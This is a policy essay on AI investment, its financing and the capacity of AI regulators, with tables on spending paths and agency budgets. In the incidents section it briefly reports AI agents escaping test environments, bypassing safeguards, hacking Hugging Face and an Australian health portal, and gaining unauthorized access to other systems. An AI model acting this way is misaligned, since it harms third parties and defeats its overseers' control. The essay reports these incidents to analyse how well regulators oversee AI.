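Absorption limits make companies reach their financial limits sooner. If memory prices double, a company's cash and credit buy fewer servers. If suppliers demand payment in advance, the company has to borrow before it has anything to rent out.

Moody's expects the five largest American hyperscalers and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, to spend more than $800 billion on capital investments in 2026. In the twelve months to June, the six companies generated $644 billion of cash after paying dividends. They have to cover the remaining $150 billion or more by borrowing, selling shares or using savings. Moody's expects this spending to pass $1 trillion in 2027.

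AI spending is now straining companies that used to produce far more cash than they needed. By late October, Alphabet had reported negative free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) for two quarters in a row, Amazon's was negative $42.4 billion over its latest reporting period, and Meta was trying to raise nearly $100 billion by selling shares (Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*). JPMorgan expects companies to raise $450 billion for AI from investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026.

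Bonds are only part of what the companies owe. According to Key4biz, Moody's found that in mid-2026 the five hyperscalers had about $770 billion of adjusted debt, plus $2.8 trillion of commitments that this figure mostly excludes. According to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026), these commitments include leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and had grown from $350 billion in 2023.

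About $1 trillion of the total is for data center leases that have not started. A hyperscaler signs such a lease while another company is still constructing the building, and usually records the lease as a liability only when it can start using the building. Meta alone has disclosed about $347 billion of these leases (The Business Times' *The huge lurking leverage of AI hyperscalers*).

Many of the payments that make up the $2.8 trillion are due years from now, and in return the companies will get buildings and chips that should earn revenue. Adding the $2.8 trillion to their debt, for a total of $3.6 trillion, would therefore overstate what they owe today. But the commitments make spending harder to cut. A hyperscaler that loses confidence in AI in 2028 will still owe rent on data centers it ordered in 2026.

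Mark Habib, who leads digital infrastructure at the rating agency S&P, thinks the top hyperscalers have more AI-linked debt than they have disclosed, partly because they effectively guarantee some projects built by others. He saw no need to change their ratings, although S&P had already downgraded Oracle to the lowest investment grade in July (iTnews' *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*).

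CoreWeave is closer to the limit. In the first nine months of 2026, it spent $23.6 billion in cash on property and equipment, while its operations brought in $5.6 billion. Its third-quarter operating profit was $207 million, less than its $846 million of net interest (Globes' *הימורים על פשיטת רגל*). In late November, one of its bonds yielded 18%, and the price of insuring its debt implied a more than 70% chance of default within five years (The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*). That percentage probably overstates the risk, because the price also includes compensation to sellers for bearing it.

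Yet the company was discussing a new $4.5 billion loan at only 7% to 7.5%, and potential lenders had shown enough interest to cover it. The loan is secured by chips that Meta has contracted to use, so lenders are relying largely on Meta. Weaker companies can therefore keep building as long as a richer one promises to pay. This delays the point at which a lack of financing stops them, but makes more of the boom depend on a few hyperscalers.

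### Rise, plateau or bust

Forecasters disagree about what happens after 2027. S&P expects six American companies to spend more than $7 trillion on data centers and other AI-related capex from 2025 to 2030. If they spend about $0.4 trillion in 2025, $0.8 trillion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, that leaves $4.8 trillion for 2028 to 2030, which would require spending to grow by about 25% a year.

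JPMorgan expects AI capital spending by all companies to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος). UBS thinks spending growth could peak in 2027, after which spending could still rise, but more slowly.

The table gives estimates of how each path would affect the world's working compute and the pace of development. They assume that the compute bought each year grows 2.5-fold until 2027, that each dollar then buys 1.4 times as much every year as the year before, and that nobody retires any chips. The last column also assumes that R&D keeps its share of compute and that time horizons grow at the same rate as R&D compute.

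| Path | Spending after 2027 | Growth of working compute in 2028 | In 2029 | Time for time horizons to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued rise | Up 25% a year | 2.1-fold | 1.9-fold | 12–13 months |
| Plateau | Flat | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold | 14–17 months |
| Sharp fall | Halves, then flat | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | About 24 months |

The doubling times are only useful for comparing the paths, since time horizons have recently grown much faster than this rule predicts. The world's compute would keep growing even after spending halved, because companies would still be adding chips to a stock that was mostly new.

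The case for a continued rise in spending is that customers want more computing than companies can supply. UBS says demand exceeded capacity sooner than expected, and Moody's does not expect demand for AI computing to weaken in 2027. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by 48% in a year, while its capital spending grew by about 30%. CoreWeave has contracts worth $132.5 billion, but it will collect that money only if it delivers the computing and its customers can pay.

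A plateau in spending might slow AI less than the table implies. Much of the increase in spending in 2027 comes from higher prices, which could fall once new factories open and buyers compete less. If server prices returned to their 2026 level, the $920 billion that TrendForce expects companies to spend on AI servers in 2027 would buy 41% more servers. Companies could then get more compute each year without spending more.

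The case for a bust is mainly financial. Elon Musk says that lenders have "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue, and predicts that few will survive. He has an interest in the matter, because his company SpaceX has borrowed $40 billion for AI chips, and CoreWeave's new loan suggests that he exaggerates. But UBS also reports weaker demand for the big technology companies' bonds. Moody's warns that many private loans fall due between 2027 and 2029, when weaker borrowers may struggle to replace them at higher interest rates (The Standard's *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says*).

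A bust would probably slow frontier development more than the table suggests. If investors withdrew, OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer afford to rent as much compute, so they would have to cut research to keep serving paying customers. Google could keep funding its AI work from advertising profits, so fewer companies might remain at the frontier. Universities and small developers could rent the unwanted chips cheaply and might catch up a little.

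They would have only a few years to do so. If the compute bought each year grows 2.5-fold, chips from the last year of the boom make up 60% of the stock when it ends. With an average life of three to six years, most of those chips would be obsolete early in the 2030s. They might last somewhat longer in a bust, because owners usually retire working chips when better ones make them uneconomic, and fewer companies would be buying better ones. But Microsoft now puts about 75% of its capital spending into short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier, so a growing share of what the boom builds will not last long after it ends.

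The buildings, grid connections and memory factories would last much longer. A company that bought a bankrupt data center would get the power connection its previous owner had waited years for, and would only need new chips. If investors came back after a bust, their money could therefore add compute faster than the same amount does today.

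## What regulatory capacity is and how much there is

Premise 4 is that regulatory capacity grows more slowly than AI develops. There are several measures of the pace of AI, such as time horizons and the ECI, but no agreed measure of regulatory capacity. People usually use budgets or staff numbers instead, which can be misleading. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, but it can't make companies hand over documents.

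### The parts of regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity, the ability to learn what is happening, judge it and act in time, has six parts:

- legal powers, meaning what the regulator can force a company to do, such as disclose documents or withdraw a model
- information about the models companies have and what has gone wrong with them
- expertise, or staff who can test a model and tell whether a company's own tests are any good
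- money for salaries, computing and outside help
- time to reach a decision while it still matters
- independence, which lets the regulator publish findings that the industry or the government dislikes

More of one part of regulatory capacity doesn't always make up for a lack of another. An agency with 500 testers but no access to unreleased models can't find a dangerous capability before release, and hiring 500 more wouldn't help. An agency with full access but only two testers would gain a lot from a third.

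Regulatory capacity is different from the will to use it. An EU official quoted anonymously in The New Indian Express admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. So if the EU never fines an AI company, we can't conclude that it was unable to.

Capacity is also different from the quality of the rules. The EU has shelved a plan for AI liability rules that would have made it easier to hold developers responsible for harm. More inspectors wouldn't fill that gap, because they can only enforce existing law.

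Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, distinguishes between what a regulator puts in (rules, staff, money), how companies behave, and what happens to the problem the rules were meant to solve. He thinks what happens to the problem is nearly always the best test of a regulator, but it is also the hardest test to apply to AI. The worst harms that regulators worry about have not happened, so their absence so far is weak evidence of whether regulation works. Counts of smaller incidents are ambiguous too, because they rise when companies get better at noticing and reporting them.

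Companies' behavior is easier to observe than regulators' capacity. In August 2026 the EU found more than 30 AI companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data, which is a direct measure of non-compliance. Most comparisons between countries still count inputs, such as the number of AI laws. Even with good data on inputs, we couldn't tell how much is enough, because there is no agreed minimum for an AI regulator's staff or budget like the one bank regulators have agreed on for banks' capital.

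### Washington, London and Brussels

Three public bodies do much of the official testing and supervision of frontier models outside China. Late in 2026 they compared as follows:

| | CAISSI (United States) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Binding since August 2026 |
| Main source of information | Voluntary testing | Voluntary testing | Mandatory reports and formal requests |
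| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | About 125, of whom 36 evaluate models |
| Annual budget | About $10 million | £66 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Increase proposed or announced | To $28 million | £120 million extra | More staff, with no agreed number |

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small unit of the US Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, and the AI Safety Institute before that. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

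CAISI's leadership has changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director (Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The acting director, Arvind Raman, also runs the Commerce Department office that oversees the center (Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

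Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. CAISSI could also gain influence and lose independence at the same time.

CAISI certainly lacked influence before. Transformer reports that it has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington and seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government forced the model offline. But the test results apparently had little effect on that decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Neither the government nor the AI companies are legally required to act on the center's findings.

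The episode also shows that the United States can act against a frontier developer very quickly. The Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the administration held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The country has both expertise and the power to act, but they are in different offices, so a larger budget for CAISI would add to the expertise without connecting it to that power.

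The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on companies' cooperation. It lists funding of £66 million per financial year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. That fits ABC News' estimate that CAISI has one-eighth as much, though Transformer puts the ratio at almost six to one. Anthropic's documentation for Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. The UK institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, so its findings can reach the prime minister directly.

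In November, however, the British government could only ask AI companies to be more transparent. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the request, which came with an offer of the institute's help in evaluating models. A company that refused would risk bad publicity and a worse relationship with the government, but would not be fined.

Even the institute's expertise has limits that money can't quickly remove. It wrote in a letter to the prime minister that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). A regulator can hire people who know the best available tests, but they can't establish whether a model is safe if the tests aren't good enough to show it.

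The EU's AI Office has powers that the other two lack. According to Mondaq, it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. A provider that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

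The office has few people to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 in the unit that evaluates models. If each of the five frontier developers in Epoch AI's estimates released one major model every three months, the unit would have 20 models to examine each year and could spend at most 1.8 person-years on each. The UK institute, with 100 technical staff, could spend at most five. The work needed would vary between models, because a model that resembles its predecessor needs much less new testing than one that can suddenly break into computer networks.

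The rest of the AI Office has many duties besides frontier safety. It checks compliance with copyright rules and supervises some AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. On 2 December 2026 it also began sharing enforcement of a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

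Governments plan to spend more. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the institute. If the government spread that over three years, the institute's annual funding would rise by about 60%. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, says the AI Office has far too few staff for the risks.

The US budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would cut funding for the laboratory programs of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), from $844 million to $729 million. A bill in Congress would give CAISI $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor expects the center to need closer to $100 million (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more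 resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

### One dollar for every $80,000

The gap between AI spending and public oversight looks most dramatic as a ratio. Using the hyperscalers' expected capex for 2026:

$794 billion ÷ $10 million = 79,400

The hyperscalers invest about $80,000 worldwide for every dollar the US government gives CAISI, and about $9,000 for every dollar of the UK institute's funding. The US figure is $58,000 if we instead use Goldman Sachs' estimate of AI investment inside the United States.

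If hyperscaler capex reaches $1.2 trillion in 2027, the ratio of the American center's budget to that spending will be 1 to 43,000 with a budget of $28 million and 1 to 120,000 with a budget of $10 million. The lower budget is realistic, because CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the previous two years. Its budget has therefore shrunk after inflation, and by this measure premise 4 is clearly true of CAISI.

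But the ratio is a poor measure of whether a regulator can do its job. If memory chips double in price, capex rises and the ratio gets worse, even though the regulator has no new models to test. The same happens when two companies build duplicate data centers to serve customers with existing models.

Older industries give a better sense of scale. The first three rows of the table use rounded American figures from around 2024. The industry total is annual revenue, because capital spending would make a mature industry look small. The nuclear figure assumes that reactors sell about 780 billion kilowatt-hours a year at 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

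| Public body | Budget | Revenue of the industry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $0.95 billion | $35 billion | 1 to 40 |
| Federal Aviation Administration, safety office | $1.8 billion | $250 billion (airlines) | 1 to 140 |
| Food and Drug Administration, medicines program | $2.4 billion | $490 billion | 1 to 200 |
| CAISSI | $0.01 billion | $100 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 1 to 10,000 |

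The three older regulators' work depends on what they have to inspect, so the fivefold difference between them doesn't show that nuclear power has too much safety oversight or medicines too little. The nuclear commission has around 2,800 staff for 94 operating reactors, or about 30 for each, and a reactor needs roughly the same inspections whatever the price of electricity. The medicines program has more to do when companies submit more drugs, which can happen without sales rising.

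Budgets also leave out the work that regulators make companies do. A drug company pays for the clinical trials of its own product, which can cost far more than the government's review of the results. The AI Act similarly requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. A small regulator can supervise a large industry this way if it can tell good tests from bad ones.

CAISI isn't really comparable with the other three, because it doesn't grant licenses or enforce rules. Still, its ratio of budget to revenue is one-fiftieth of the medicines program's, and the choice of accounting measure can't explain a difference that large. To match that program's share of revenue, the United States would have to spend about $500 million a year on overseeing OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that the $100 million mentioned in Congress, which would be a tenfold increase, is modest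 by the standards of other industries where mistakes can kill people, though the $500 million isn't an estimate of what AI oversight needs.

### What regulators knew, and when

The incidents of 2026 test regulators' capacity more directly than any budget does. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role twelve days later, on 21 July.

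In September, it emerged that an OpenAI agent had also bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian Medicare portal containing government health statistics (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Australia learned of this only after the fact. It didn't host the training run and had no inspectors watching it, so it could find out only from its own security logs or from someone who knew. Doubling the staff of an Australian AI regulator would not have shortened the delay much, but requiring OpenAI to warn the victims of its agents might have, if OpenAI itself had known about the breach.

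Developers don't always notice what their models do. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which its Claude models had gained access to other organizations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. A regulator can't make a company disclose something it hasn't noticed, but could require it to keep better records and check them sooner.

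Europe's wait for Mythos shows that a foreign regulator's access to the most capable models can depend as much on relations with Washington as on law or staff. The New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to test the model after American export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. The AI Office can fine a developer that obstructs an evaluation, but a fine is of little use when the developer's own government forbids it to share the model. The UK institute, which has no such powers, had already found vulnerabilities in Mythos that Anthropic listed in the model's documentation.

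The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq gives the date as 29 August.) In some requests, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitored models already on the market. It sent others to the 30 or more companies that had not published training-data summaries.

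On 6 November, 120 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, this time specifically about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

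The EU now has formal channels for information, and companies are using them, but regulators haven't yet learned much from the reports. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable in the first months of a new system. A more lasting problem is that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and experts cited by Hardwareluxx think it therefore doesn't apply. The Commission argues that it does apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If a court sided with the companies, the AI Office would lose its authority over some of the most alarming events of the year, even if it kept all its staff.

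### The EU's timetable and the next model

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal had no provisions for general-purpose models, and legislators wrote a chapter on them only after ChatGPT became popular during the negotiations. The Act then took effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | First bans, for example on social scoring |
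| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

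Frontier developers work on a much shorter cycle. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 about three months later, in February 2026. At that rate, a developer could release around 21 models between the Commission's proposal and the day the AI Office could enforce the rules for frontier models. Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. If that continued, they would double four times, a sixteenfold increase, during the 16-month postponement of the rules on hiring and credit.

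These comparisons need some care because the postponed duties apply to organizations that build or use AI in sensitive settings, often with systems older and simpler than frontier models. A bank's credit-scoring software doesn't become sixteen times as risky when the best model can complete a task sixteen times as long. The effect of the delay depends on how many banks and employers adopt AI before the rules apply. The postponement is therefore evidence that regulation is lagging behind adoption. The EU kept its August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

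A regulator also doesn't need a new law for every new model. Creating the AI Office's powers was slow, but the office can now use the same powers for each release. European capacity grew very little for five years and then jumped in a single day, so any comparison with the pace of AI that assumes steady growth is misleading. A better test of premise 4 is whether the office can finish examining one model before the next arrives. On 9 November, eleven weeks after sending its first requests, it was still analyzing the answers. By the three-month mark, a week or two later, a developer on Anthropic's schedule would have replaced the model it was asked about.

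## Whether heavy investment weakens or strengthens regulators

Premise 5 is that AI investment itself widens the gap between AI development and regulatory capacity. Investment could do this by leaving regulators less time to examine each model, drawing experts out of government, making regulators rely on firms' own information, funding lobbying and election campaigns, or making governments fear an AI downturn. Investment could also help regulators, because a few rich companies with large buildings are easy to find, can pay for their own supervision, and attract voters' attention.

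Some of these mechanisms get stronger as the AI investment share rises. Others depend on how few firms control AI or on how fast it develops. If concentration is what weakens regulators, lower spending by the same few firms would do little to help.

### Less time for each model

If five developers each release a major model every three months, an agency has 20 models a year to examine. If more investment shortens the interval to two months, there are 30, and the agency needs 50% more staff to test each one as thoroughly as before.

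Extra staff can't shorten every test. If a six-week test starts when a model is released, its results describe the developer's latest model for about seven weeks when releases are three months apart, but for less than three weeks when they are two months apart. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by Moritz von Knebel for the Canadian AI institute Mila, argues that traditional regulation relied on fairly stable technologies, and that AI no longer leaves time to reflect and to test its effects.

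But governments can make developers wait. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the regulator has finished its review, however quickly the company's laboratories work. The United States has no such rule for AI, yet it halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Delaying a release helps less with dangers that arise before release, such as when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

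Investment matters to this mechanism only to the extent that it speeds up AI development. If AI spending levelled off, even at a record share of GDP, progress would probably slow and regulators would have more time for each model.

### Pay and the loss of experts

Few people understand frontier models well enough to test them, and an investment boom raises their pay. Von Knebel reports that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more. The main US federal pay scale tops out just below $200,000 a year, while frontier developers advertise base salaries above $300,000 for experienced research engineers and usually add shares. When those shares are rising quickly in value, engineers who move into government give up even more money.

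The UK's AI Security Institute recruits in much the same market and has more than 100 technical staff, so governments can hire experts if they try hard enough. Pay doesn't explain all of CAISI's problems, since the White House removed a director who had come from Anthropic.

Industry pay can also affect the experts who stay in government, because they may hope for a job with the companies they regulate. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later joined industry became more supportive of it in their last year in office. However, some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness shows competence. Banning regulators from industry jobs for some years after they leave would reduce the temptation to favor companies, but would also make government work less attractive to the people government most needs.

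The pay gap depends mainly on the investment share, because a larger share gives developers more money to compete for a limited number of experts. Concentration could even narrow the gap, because a single dominant developer would have fewer rivals bidding for its staff.

### Capture and the firms' own information

Regulatory capture means steering regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Von Knebel uses the distinction between strong and weak capture that Daniel Carpenter and David Moss introduced in 2013. Under strong capture, regulation leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, while under weak capture it is significantly worse than it could be but still better than nothing.

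Suppose the best possible safety rule would prevent $10 billion of harm a year and cost $2 billion to follow, for a net benefit of $8 billion. If companies weaken it until it prevents only $4 billion of harm at the same cost, the public still gains $2 billion, and the regulatory capture is weak. If it prevents only $1 billion of harm, the public loses $1 billion, and the capture is strong. Scrapping the rule would help the public in the second case but harm it in the first, so showing that an industry influenced a rule isn't enough to justify scrapping it.

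Regulatory capture can also produce strict rules. Von Knebel cites the large credit rating agencies, which successfully lobbied for an official designation that made it hard for competitors to enter their market. A big AI developer might similarly welcome safety tests that a start-up couldn't afford.

AI regulators are especially exposed to what von Knebel calls information capture, because most of the knowledge about frontier models is inside the companies that make them. A company can overwhelm a regulator with complicated material or pass on only the evidence that suits it, and a regulator without its own experts may not notice. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, wants Congress to question the companies under oath about basic matters, including which models they are training, how much compute they are using and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety test results.

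Von Knebel argues that Boeing lobbied for the right to certify its own aircraft, and that this contributed to the 737 MAX disasters because critical safety problems went undetected.

But nearly every regulator depends on information from the firms it oversees, and many still do their jobs well. Drug regulators rely on trials that manufacturers pay for, but they can demand the data and penalize a company that falsifies it. American officials already have some similar powers over AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for information about safety incidents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

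Regulators rely on AI firms for information mostly because knowledge is concentrated in a few companies, which would still know far more than anyone else if AI spending halved. Rapid development increases this reliance by making outsiders' knowledge outdated. Industry could also dominate expert advice before the present boom. The EU's expert group on AI ethics, which published its guidelines in 2019, had only four ethicists among its 52 members, and von Knebel describes how it dropped proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens.

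### Lobbying

As companies invest more in AI, they have more to lose from an unwelcome rule, and so more reason to lobby against it. Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In early 2026, six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) employed 307 lobbyists, which Fortune (2026) calculates is about one for every two members of Congress.

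Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a quarterly record for lobbying spending between July and September 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, notes that the spike came as the industry faced bipartisan criticism and the prospect of more regulation. POGO puts the three companies' combined spending for the quarter at $7.5 million, up 61% from a year earlier, but their filings add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia reporting under tax rules while the other two report under the lobbying law. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

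OpenAI and Anthropic together reported spending $9.4 million on lobbying in the first nine months of the year. That is nearly as much as CAISI's annual budget, but a tiny fraction of the hyperscalers' capital spending. The two companies could afford it even if AI investment were a hundredth of its present size.

Heavy investment makes lobbying more valuable. At the 200-megawatt campus described earlier, leaving the computing equipment idle for a year wastes about $1.1 billion. If $10 million of lobbying reduced the chance of a one-year delay by one percentage point, it would save about $11 million on average.

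It is much harder to show that the lobbying works. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that filings list what a company spent and the topics it lobbied on, but not which side it took or whether it got the decision it wanted. AI companies have already failed to persuade Congress to ban state regulation of AI, according to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026).

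Two cases involving Nvidia offer stronger hints of industry influence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. It also describes a Commerce Department investigation of Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips to China. The investigation ran for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and the timing doesn't prove otherwise. But if personal access to the president matters as much as the H200 decision suggests, the spending reported in lobbying filings understates the industry's influence.

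Companies also lobby the government for help, some of which could improve safety. OpenAI, for example, has discussed antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Such protection could let developers warn each other about dangerous behavior, though it could also make collusion easier.

Lobbying depends on both the investment share, which raises the stakes, and how concentrated the industry is. When a few companies would get most of the benefit from blocking a rule, each has good reason to pay for lobbying instead of leaving it to the others.

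### Campaign money in 2026

AI money also went into the November 2026 US midterms, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs backed opposing sides on AI regulation. The totals in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

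| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyzed campaign finance records a week before the election and found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

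The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. He lost, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly to the campaign against Bores that Brockman, the company's president, backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future.

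The network also spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. It put more than $4 million into a Senate race in South Carolina, but its candidate lost, even though the state usually votes Republican. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress will now fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending.

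Opponents of AI regulation may be able to block a federal bill without winning many elections. The bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so they need to stop it at only one point. A donation that secures a meeting with one committee chair could help them more than one that elects a sympathetic newcomer.

AI wealth paid for much of the spending on both sides. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, the nonprofit linked to Public First. Sledge notes, however, that Anthropic barred the group from spending its donation on elections. The example of the rating agencies is a reason to look closely at the rules Anthropic supports, since Anthropic would have to follow them and might gain if smaller rivals couldn't.

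Campaign money depends more on concentration than on the investment share. It comes from a few very rich people and companies, who disagree with each other.

### When growth depends on AI

A government that relies on AI spending for growth has a reason not to restrain that spending. According to The Tribune, UBS estimates that AI infrastructure added around 0.75 percentage points to US GDP growth in the first half of 2026, and that rising AI share prices boosted growth further by making households wealthier.

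This contribution to growth comes from the *increase* in AI spending. If AI investment stayed at 1.8% of GDP next year, it would add almost nothing beyond its share of ordinary growth. If it fell by a quarter, it would subtract about 0.45 percentage points, though lower imports would offset part of that loss. A president facing an election could therefore worry about a rule even if it only stopped AI spending from rising.

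People who have never chosen to invest in AI also depend on AI companies' share prices, because many pension and retirement funds track the whole stock market and so automatically hold the largest AI companies. Nvidia alone is worth about $6 trillion. If a fund has 8% of its money in Nvidia and the shares fall by a sixth, a saver with $100,000 in the fund loses about $1,300.

In November 2026, Nvidia lost roughly a sixth of its value, or $1 trillion, in the days after Huang resigned over a personal scandal. According to Lau and colleagues, President Trump and Vice President Vance then pressed the company's directors to take him back, and they reinstated him after 11 days. The president may have been motivated by concern for the stock market, his close relationship with Huang, or both. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that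 he has also threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers abroad. That threat makes more sense if he values the spending as well as the technology.

The same administration stopped Fable in the middle of the boom. It also added Megaspeed to an export blacklist on the day Nvidia reinstated Huang. So dependence on AI doesn't prevent a government from acting against one model or company, especially when rivals can pick up the business. Dependence should matter more for rules that would reduce spending across the industry, such as a cap on the size of training runs. The United States hasn't tried one, so this part of the argument is untested.

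Dependence can also be a reason to regulate. Governments supervise banks closely because so many people suffer when banks fail. Some legislators are already preparing for an AI bust. House progressives introduced a resolution on 29 October opposing any bailout of AI companies (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). But the resolution wouldn't bind a later Congress, which might support a bailout if pensions were collapsing.

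This mechanism depends more directly on the investment share than the others do, so it should be much stronger in the United States than in Britain or the EU, where the investment boom is smaller. European governments may still depend on American AI in other ways.

### Few firms and visible sites

Regulators today need to watch only a handful of frontier AI developers, whose chips come from a few suppliers and sit in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. If thousands of small firms could train frontier models in ordinary offices, regulators would struggle even to find them. When the White House wanted a voluntary agreement on AI safety in September 2026, it needed signatures from only six companies.

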